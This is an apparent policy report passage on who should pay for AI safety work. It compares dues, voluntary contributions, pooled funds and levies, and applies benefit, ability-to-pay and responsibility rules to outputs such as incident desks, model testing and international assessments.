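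Government was the main funder of AIDS vaccine research around 2000, while philanthropy appears to be the main source of grants for outside AI alignment research. The US National Institutes of Health spent $250 million on AIDS vaccines in 2000, roughly three-quarters of the $300–350 million world total, and companies spent about $50 million in 2001. The main visible grants for outside alignment research come to roughly $120 million, and two philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave about three-fifths of that. These figures cover different periods, include some work on other subjects, and leave out universities' own budgets and the staff of national institutes, so the share is only a rough guide.

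More government money would reduce dependence on a few donors, but governments have their own biases. Most American research on HIV vaccines concerned the strains found in North America, and nobody knew whether the resulting vaccines would work against the strains in Africa. A national alignment programme could likewise neglect failures that appear mainly in other languages.

### What the tree misses for AI

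The tree has no question about time. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate would be 16 times as large after two years. If a fund took two years to negotiate and kept its original budget, that budget would be a sixteenth as large relative to this spending as its designers had planned. The Global Fund for AI had been under discussion for nearly two years by July 2026, when Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for it soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By then more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated training centres for a UN-supported network. Lending an existing centre is much quicker than agreeing on a new budget.

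Secrecy makes it hard for funders to know what they are buying. In the AIDS study, drug companies would not reveal their research spending, and nobody could work out how much of the knowledge was public and how much was a trade secret. AI developers are similarly guarded. A public funder could spend $5 million on a method that a developer already has but has not published. For tests of unreleased models, the first question is who has a legal right to examine the model, and the second is where the money comes from.

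Also, only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI models. The tree helps to decide who should pay for the work, but a government can require these companies to do it. A rule that every developer must test its models costs the treasury little beyond enforcement.

Having few producers can also make agreement easier. Barrett, in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, finds that asymmetries between countries make it easier to supply a cross-border public good, much as in Olson's privileged groups. The asymmetries between countries in AI are extreme.

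Unfortunately, the countries with the most at stake are also rivals. The tree divides governments into developed and developing ones, but that division has become less clear since 2001. Brazil and South Africa now support the bonds that finance vaccines, and China, India and Indonesia contribute to the Pandemic Fund. For AI it is more useful to separate the states that compete to build the most advanced systems from those that don't. The tree can then include another question, based on Blomquist and colleagues' distinction between entangled and separable work. Rivals can share the cost of an incident desk or a testing protocol, while each pays for its own entangled research or shares it with allies.

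Politics can also rule out some channels before anyone compares them. Governments asked the United Nations only for voluntary options to finance AI capacity-building, which excluded dues and compulsory levies.

### Adding aggregation and excludability

Two of Sandler's properties are easy to add to the tree. After finding a likely payer, a funder can ask whether the producer can stop others from using the output, and whether the total supplied depends on the sum of all efforts, the smallest effort or the largest. The table applies both questions to the six outputs.

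| Output | Answer from the tree alone | Answer with the two extra questions |
|---|---|---|
| Published alignment method | Grants from governments and foundations | A few large grant programmes, which pay only if the researchers publish |
| Open testing tool | Grants from governments and foundations | One grant for the design, then shared yearly payments for upkeep |
| Test of one company's model | A fee from the company | The same fee, with a rule that every developer of powerful models takes the test |
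| Incident-reporting network | Fees from members | Dues that are close to zero for poor countries, plus grants to connect them |
| Inspections under an agreement | Fees from the countries under inspection | The same fees, plus a reserve so that a country can't delay an inspection by not paying |
| International scientific assessment | Public grants | The same grants; a few donors are enough, and more would mainly protect its independence |

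The extra questions matter most for the incident network, where they reverse the original answer. For alignment research, they change the conditions of the grant more than its source. An unconditional grant to a company might fund a trade secret, so the grant must require publication. Because alignment research is a best-shot good, its funders don't need to recruit every government.

Sandler also considers which institution should do the work. An organisation with offices, accountants and spare staff can often take on a second public good more cheaply than a new organisation could (economies of scope). This is another reason to put the incident desk inside an existing body, at least until that body has no spare capacity left.

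### Scoring the channels for AI safety

Dues, voluntary contributions, pooled funds and levies have all been used long enough to compare on the seven criteria. The scores are for financing AI safety work and run from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). Like the 2001 ratings, they are judgements, and a reasonable person could set several of them a point higher or lower.

| Criterion | Dues | Voluntary contributions | Pooled fund | Levy |
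|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 3: any work that members agree on | 3: anything a donor likes | 2: research and poor countries' costs, but not tests of unreleased models | 3: any purpose the law names |
| Amount | 2: enough for an incident desk, probably not for a large laboratory | 2: four donors for the UN panel on AI | 2: £27 million for the Alignment Project | 3: $50 million a year from OpenAI alone at 0.1% |
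| Sustainability | 2: the nuclear inspectorate's dues held steady, but the UN collected only 77% in 2025 | 1: WHO had to shrink when its largest donor left | 2: the Global Fund's pledges fell 28% in one round | 3: the oil pollution levy has run since 1978, though France diverted its air ticket levy |
| Fairness | 3: shares follow national income | 1: only six countries at first gave a fair share to the Covid-19 partnership | 2: the ozone fund uses the UN scale, but most funds take what donors offer | 2: the industry pays, but may pass the cost on to users |
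| Flexibility | 1: members renegotiate slowly and often freeze budgets | 3: donors can start, change or stop at will | 2: reviewers can move money between projects, unless donors earmark it | 1: changing what it covers takes a new law |
| Administrative simplicity | 3: one formula, and existing bodies already send bills | 2: constant fundraising and many reports to donors | 2: boards and reviewers, but fewer if one government runs it | 1: someone has to define AI revenue |
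| Political feasibility | 1: no AI body seems to have its own dues | 3: the UN panel reported within a year of its creation | 2: the Alignment Project took seven months, but the Global Fund for AI is still a proposal | 1: governments have postponed the shipping charge twice |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 |

The totals are so close that the ranking depends largely on the weight given to each criterion. If a funder counts sustainability twice, dues and the levy tie for first with 17 points each. If it counts political feasibility twice instead, voluntary contributions come first with 18. A ministry that publishes a ranking should therefore publish its weights too.

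A worse problem with adding up scores is that a good score on one criterion can make up for a failure on another. A levy that no parliament will pass raises nothing, however stable and generous it would have been. A better method is to decide which criteria are essential for an output and reject any channel that fails one of them.

An incident desk needs money every year, which rules out purely voluntary contributions. It should also start soon, which rules out new dues and an international levy. Only the pooled fund scores at least 2 on both sustainability and political feasibility, and it has no 1 on any other criterion. A voluntary contribution is fine for a prize or a single research project, because it does little damage if the donor loses interest after three years. Testing companies' models requires a law anyway to secure access, and the same law can impose a fee, so a national levy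 is much more feasible for testing than its score in the table implies.

The choice also doesn't have to be permanent. A few governments could start the incident desk with a pooled fund for three years and write into the founding agreement that dues begin in the fourth. Governments would probably agree to dues more easily at the start, when payment is still years away, than after somebody else has paid for several years.

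## Who should pay for outputs that benefit different groups?

A pooled fund for an incident desk can collect from five governments or from 150, and the choice affects the desk's size and whose problems it works on. Economists usually start from the idea that those who benefit from a public good should pay for it and make decisions about it. This is hard to apply to AI safety because some outputs protect a company's customers, others a group of allies, and others countries that can't afford to pay.

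### Matching payers to beneficiaries

Olson (1969) named this idea in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*, which discusses how to divide work among levels of government. For example, a town should run its street lamps, and a nation should run its army. Under a closely related principle, subsidiarity, the smallest body that includes everyone affected makes each decision. In a 2002 study of regional public goods, Arce and Sandler give the example of a disease that threatens five West African countries. Those five should decide together how to respond, and the rest of the world need not take part.

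If the group that pays is smaller than the group that benefits, it ignores the benefits to outsiders and spends too little. The shortfall can grow as more of the benefit spills over. In the model in Bloch and Zenginobuz (2006), *The Effect of Spillovers on the Provision of Local Public Goods*, larger spillovers between neighbouring jurisdictions reduce the total they provide when spillovers are equal in both directions. Small jurisdictions always cut their spending, but large ones may raise theirs.

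If too many countries share the bill, they can spend too much. Suppose a laboratory that tests models in the languages of ten neighbouring countries would cost 80 and be worth 60 to them and nothing to anyone else, so it isn't worth building. If all UN members shared the bill and those ten paid 10% of it, they would pay only 8 and would lobby hard for the laboratory. A large group also takes longer to agree on anything, because governments with little interest in the subject still have to be persuaded.

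### Why not a separate body for every output?

Taken literally, fiscal equivalence would give each public good its own organisation with its own members. Arce and Sandler point out that countries would then belong to a great many overlapping bodies, and discuss several reasons to accept a looser match.

For AI, the main reason to produce the outputs in one organisation is economies of scope. If six separate organisations, one for each output, each spent $3 million a year on offices, lawyers and accountants, their overheads would total $18 million. A single organisation might manage with $7 million. The $11 million saved is about what a typical national AI safety institute spends in a year.

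Responsibility also depends on capacity. Under subsidiarity, the West African regional organisation, ECOWAS, would have been responsible for controlling river blindness, but it lacked the means, so the World Health Organization ran the programme. The way contributions combine affects who should pay as well. Arce and Sandler favour worldwide pooling for best-shot goods, since it can support one large effort, and regional funding for weakest-link goods, since neighbours are better placed to notice who is falling behind.

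Combining jobs in one organisation can discourage funders, a drawback that doesn't appear in its overheads. For example, an organisation might run an incident desk, which rich countries want, and train AI engineers, which poorer countries want. Neither group can see exactly how the staff divide their time. Each worries that its money will support the other's project and holds some back, so both projects end up short. Economists call this a common agency problem. Keeping separate accounts and publishing how staff spend their time would reduce it.

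An organisation can also hide conflicts between its goals. Arce and Sandler mention the UN, where one agency's efforts to promote development may clash with another's to protect the environment. An agency that promotes the use of AI might likewise be slow to publicise AI accidents. The incident desk could therefore share a building and payroll with other teams, but it should decide independently when to issue a warning.

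### Benefit, ability to pay and responsibility

Fiscal equivalence determines which countries belong in the group, but not how they should split the cost. They can pay according to how much they gain, how rich they are, or how much of the risk they cause.

Paying by benefit is the rule closest to Olson's principle. Few governments openly defend it in AI debates, but several take positions that lead to it. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from the General Assembly's September meeting. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop AI according to its own goals and priorities. Nigeria's vice president, speaking for President Tinubu, refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". A government that thinks the dangers are exaggerated expects little benefit from safety work, so it would owe little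 under this rule. Finland and Norway, by contrast, launched an appeal for independent testing of powerful models before release, which 22 leaders supported, and those countries would be the first asked to pay.

The benefit rule is less favorable to poor countries than it seems. American agencies value a life at $10 million, nearly 120 times average US income. The same multiple in Ethiopia gives roughly $100,000, so a warning that saved 100 lives would be worth $1 billion in the United States and $10 million in Ethiopia. Ethiopia would pay very little, but if payment also determined influence, the dangers it faces would be given very little weight.

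Poorer countries mostly argue for ability to pay, together with support for their own AI work. At the September meeting, the Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister backed the proposed UN fund for AI capacity, and Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue for redistributing resources. They note that only 27% of people in low-income countries have access to the internet, and that many of the most talented AI researchers move abroad, which further weakens research at home. A country that educates researchers who then leave has already contributed to the laboratories that hire them. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, likewise calls for a UN-centred system that takes account of unequal development in *Advancing a Global Framework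 for AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

The ability rule also has support outside AI. In *Global Common Goods for Health*, Soucat and Kickbusch wanted global or regional taxes to pay for protection against pandemics. They calculated that $25 billion a year would be about 0.03% of a world economy of more than $75 trillion. A rule based on income makes the bill easy to calculate, but a rich country can still object to paying for something it hardly uses.

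Under the responsibility rule, whoever creates the danger pays. In AI, this means mainly the few leading developers and states whose accountability Blomquist and colleagues want to preserve. The rule also gives developers some reason to build models that are easier to test, because they have to pay for the testing.

Responsibility is hard to measure. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that almost half the world's data centres are in the United States. On that basis, the United States would owe nearly $10 million towards a $20 million incident desk, compared with $4.4 million on the UN scale. But most data centres do ordinary work, such as storing photographs. The computing power used for the largest training runs would be a better measure, though only the companies know it precisely. Revenue is easier to check, but it misses a developer that gives away a dangerous model.

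The three rules often give similar results. The United States pays a large share under any of them because it is rich, stands to lose a great deal in an AI disaster, and is home to many of the leading developers. The results differ more for countries such as Norway, which is very rich and has no leading AI developer, and India, which has a growing AI industry, a huge population to protect and a low average income.

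### A testing and incident centre

An invented example shows what happens when the rules conflict. A country offers to host a centre that tests AI models and collects reports of incidents. The centre would cost 100 and provide benefits worth 120, so the world would be better off with it. The host would receive 30 of those benefits, ten partner countries would together receive 50, and everyone else would receive 40.

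The host won't build it alone, because it would pay 100 for a benefit of 30. The host and its partners together can justify spending 80. Global funding has to cover at least the remaining 20, which would be worthwhile because the rest of the world gains 40.

If the global source adds 20, the host and its partners pay as much as they gain, so they have no reason to go ahead. If it adds 40, the rest of the world is no better off. If it adds 30, each side gains 10.

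The table shows how each rule would divide the whole bill. For ability to pay, it assumes that the host has 10% of world income, the partners 40% and everyone else 50%. For responsibility, it assumes that the host's developers create 5% of the risk, the partners' 60% and everyone else's 35%.

| Group | What the centre is worth | Bill by benefit | Bill by ability to pay | Bill by responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
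| Host | 30 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Ten partners | 50 | 41.7 | 40 | 60 |
| Everyone else | 40 | 33.3 | 50 | 35 |

Only the benefit rule leaves every group better off. Each group pays the same fraction of what it gains, here five-sixths, so every group comes out ahead whenever the total benefit exceeds the cost. Under ability to pay, everyone else loses 10, and under responsibility, the partners lose 10.

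A loss for the partners is less of an obstacle if their AI companies pay. The partner governments could raise the 60 from these companies, and their citizens would still get the benefit of 50. This makes the responsibility rule easier to accept than it looks from the table, provided the companies can't move somewhere cheaper.

The ability rule can work with a cap that keeps any group from paying more than it gains. Everyone else then pays 40, and the host and the partners split the remaining 60 in proportion to income, paying 12 and 48. Since everyone else only breaks even, the cap would have to be a little lower to give them a reason to join.

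"Everyone else" consists of about 180 countries, each of which gains only 0.2 on average and could refuse to pay, expecting the centre to open anyway. Negotiating with all of them would also be expensive. If diplomats' time and delay cost 0.2 for each of the UN's 193 members, the total would be nearly 39, almost twice the surplus of 20 that the centre creates. Negotiating among only the host and its ten partners would cost about 2. The eleven should therefore negotiate the centre's design and budget among themselves and ask an existing fund to make a single payment for the rest of the world.

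But that arrangement gives the rest of the world no say. Arce and Sandler argue that the people affected by a public good can be the right people to decide about it even when others pay for it, much as American states spend money that the federal government collects. The fund could ask for a few seats on the centre's board in return for its 30, and give some of them to countries that pay nothing.

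### Paying only the incremental cost

The global contribution of 20 is the centre's cost minus the amount the host and its partners would justify spending on their own. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) has long tried to calculate contributions in a similar way. It has funded environmental projects in developing countries since 1991, and its council endorsed a replenishment of $3.9 billion in June 2026 (GEF, 2026).

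The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays the incremental cost of a project. The GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of Incremental Cost Assessment* (2007) defines this as the extra cost of a project with global aims, compared with the project the country would have carried out without them. Suppose a country plans a $100 million coal power station, and wind turbines that supplied the same electricity would cost $130 million. The country pays the $100 million it would have spent anyway, and the GEF pays the other $30 million for the benefit to the world's climate.

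An AI fund could pay the extra cost of making a national project useful to other countries. For example, a country might plan a $10 million cybersecurity office and need another $2 million to staff it at night and send reports to an international desk in a common format. The fund would pay the $2 million.

The difficulty is establishing the baseline, meaning what the country would have done without the fund's money. If its government says it had planned only a $7 million office, the fund's share rises to $5 million for the same result, and nobody can check the claim because the plan will never be carried out. In the example of the centre, if the host and its partners claimed that it was worth only 65 to them, the gap would rise from 20 to 35, and the rest of the world would still gain by paying it.

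The GEF Evaluation Office found that the incremental cost calculation had become a formality. It reviewed 140 projects approved in 2005. Most project documents met the requirements poorly, and 64% of projects covered only half of the six required elements, such as the baseline and the alternative. Many staff didn't know whether incremental cost was a way of reasoning or a number. They found the official guidance full of jargon and copied earlier projects instead.

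The GEF Evaluation Office reports that the calculation also came too late, usually at the end of a project's preparation, when the GEF's contribution was already settled. Governments and agencies then argued about which activities to label "GEF-able". The evaluators recommended dropping the calculation but keeping the reasoning behind it, and in June 2007 the GEF's council endorsed simpler guidelines.

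The problem remains. The GEF's *Guidelines for Project Financing* still begin with a baseline, defined as the activities already under way or planned with other money. A later paper by the GEF Independent Evaluation Office calls it appealing but limiting to compare a project with what would have happened without it.

The 2007 evaluators were more confident that the GEF's money was additional. On average, the GEF paid less than 40% of the cost of the global benefits, and the evaluators took the other funders' contributions as a sign that the GEF was adding to existing funding. This is weak evidence, because those funders may have moved the money from other environmental projects. The evaluators acknowledged that they could not tell whether this had happened.

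A distinction in the GEF's 1997 procedures would be more useful to an AI fund. Some activities, such as training a national park's staff, add to what a country already does without changing it. For these, the GEF asked only for a budget and some assurance that existing funding would continue. Other activities replace one plan with a better one, such as building wind turbines instead of a coal plant. Only these needed an estimate of what the original plan would have cost.

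Poorer countries joining an incident network mostly need things they would not otherwise buy, such as reporting software, translation and a night shift, so a fund could pay fixed amounts from a price list. If a country was going to build a data centre anyway, stronger security would replace the weaker security it had planned. In that case, the fund could pay a fixed sum for reaching a published standard, whatever the government says it had intended. Some countries would get slightly too much and others too little, but none would gain by misreporting its plans.

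### Payers for the six outputs

The table combines these rules with the choice of channel from the decision tree. The main rule is the one that should determine how most of the cost is divided.

| Output | Who should pay | Channel | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment method | Richer governments and foundations now; developers once a levy exists | Pooled funds that require publication | Ability to pay, then responsibility |
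| Open testing tool | The institutes and companies that use it most | Pooled fund with agreed yearly shares | Benefit |
| Test of one company's model | The company | Fee required by national law | Responsibility |
| Incident-reporting network | All members for the central desk; richer members for connecting poorer ones | Pooled fund at first, then dues | Ability to pay |
| Inspections under an agreement | The countries under inspection, with a share from other members | Fees, and dues for a reserve | Responsibility |
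| International scientific assessment | A few richer governments and foundations | Multi-year voluntary contributions | Ability to pay |

An alignment method reaches most people through the developers that adopt it, so developers should eventually pay for the research through a levy. Until there is one, richer governments can fund the research without waiting for anyone else. Asking poorer countries to contribute would bring in little money, and they have more pressing uses for it.

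The open testing tool is easier to fund because its heaviest users are a small, identifiable group. If upkeep cost $3 million a year and ten national institutes and five developers split it equally, each would pay $200,000, which is probably less than any of them would spend on maintaining a good tool alone. Everyone else could still use the software for free. One of the fifteen might be tempted to stop paying, but it would then lose its say in which tests the tool includes.

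The costs of the incident network need the most careful division, because the country that reports an incident often isn't the one that gains. Alexander Shakow's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found the same problem with disease: information from monitoring outbreaks benefits the whole world, but governments may hide an outbreak for fear of bad publicity and economic damage. A government that reports a failure in its own AI industry takes a similar risk. It would be perverse to charge it for each report, and it may be worth paying poorer members to send them.

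Shakow also notes that nearly half of the possible outbreaks reported to the World Health Organization came from nongovernmental sources. An AI incident desk should therefore set aside some money for researchers, companies and journalists who report failures that their own governments would prefer to keep quiet.

Which ministry pays also matters. Shakow thought the World Health Organization had drifted from its global functions because its donors were aid agencies, which wanted development work in particular countries. Soucat and Kickbusch cite an estimate that only about $4.3 billion of the $25.5 billion in global health funding in 2015 went to global functions. This is another reason for technology or security ministries to pay for the incident desk itself, while aid ministries could pay to connect poorer countries.

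A country with large training runs should pay for their inspection, just as a country with chemical weapons pays for verifying their destruction. A country that signs an agreement but has no large training runs still benefits from the lower risk, so it should pay something too. Its dues can fund the inspectors' reserve.

A scientific assessment is cheap enough for a few governments to finance. Any further donors should pay first for scientists from poorer countries to take part.

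### Findings too dangerous to publish

Some research is useful only if few people see it. Suppose a national institute finds an inexpensive way to make a widely available model help design a pathogen. Publishing the details would help attackers at least as much as defenders. This is an extreme case of the safety-capability paradox that Blomquist and colleagues describe.

Keeping the finding secret makes it a club good, though everyone still benefits from the lower risk once the model is fixed. Arce and Sandler treat keeping military secrets as a weakest-link activity, since one careless member can reveal them. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 6% with three members, 18% with ten and 45% with thirty. The club should therefore be small, and its members should pay from their security budgets, because they get the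 most detailed information.

Other governments can't reasonably pay for a report they aren't allowed to read, but they can pay for results they can use, such as a repaired version of the model, a warning to stop using the old one, and safer general methods for testing models. A pooled fund could cover these while the club paid for the original discovery.

Before the research begins, the funder should settle who will decide which results stay secret. Otherwise, a company could call an embarrassing result dangerous to keep it from being published, and a government could hide a weakness so that its own spies can use it. A small panel in which neither the funder nor the company has a majority could make these decisions and publish the number of results it withheld and, in general terms, why.

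### Tests that mainly benefit one company

A test can save a developer from a lawsuit, reassure its customers and help it win contracts, so the developer should pay for it. An independent body should choose the tester.

Part of the work may still deserve public money. Suppose a test costs $1 million, with $800,000 spent on running it and $200,000 on writing new tasks that other testers could reuse. The company would pay the $800,000, and a public fund could pay the $200,000 on condition that the tasks are shared with them. The fund would again be covering the incremental cost, with the company's own test as the baseline. Incremental cost is easier to apply here because the law already requires the test.

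If the fund publishes new tasks, developers can train their models to pass them. The fund might therefore release the tasks only to other approved testers at first, and to everyone a year or two later.

A university or small start-up might not be able to afford a $1 million test, but it probably doesn't need one unless its model is powerful enough to be dangerous. In that case, a public body should test the model anyway and recover as much of the cost as it can, because the model is just as dangerous if the developer can't pay. Developers that give such models away are harder to charge because they have no sales revenue. Basing the fee on the computing power used in training would avoid this problem, since a developer that could afford the training could usually afford the test.

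### Security in countries that can't afford it

The worst-guarded site sets the level of protection for everyone, and it may be in a poor country. Usually, somebody chose to put a dangerous model there. A company that stores its model's weights in a country with cheap electricity should pay to guard them, just as it would at home. Aid is more justified when the country itself built the model, or needs a national cybersecurity office that protects many organisations at once.

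Refusing to let powerful models into poorly protected countries would be cheaper than paying for security there, but it would confirm a fear many of those countries already have. Jahangir and Hendrix quote Pakistan's foreign minister, who took calls to slow the most advanced AI seriously but said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." If richer countries want to restrict where models can go, they should at least offer to pay for the security that would lift the restriction.

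Aid for a weakest-link good can lead the recipient to do less. Suppose a country needs to spend $10 million to secure a site and plans to spend $4 million. A donor offers to pay whatever is missing and gives $6 million. The next year the country plans to spend $1 million, and the donor has to give $9 million. If the donor instead promises a fixed $6 million, payable only when inspectors confirm that the site meets the standard, the country has to pay the other $4 million itself.

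A donor can also do the work instead of sending money. During the 1995 Ebola outbreak in Zaire, a few countries sent medical staff and the rest sent cash. Arce and Sandler think this division makes sense, since some donors are much better at the work than others. Help with security is more delicate, because foreign engineers who set up a country's defenses also learn how to get past them. A country might reasonably prefer cash, or engineers from a state that isn't competing in AI.

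A country that has no cybersecurity office and no money for one has no spending to cut back. A fund can pay the full cost there, as the GEF does when a poor country can't raise a share from other sources.
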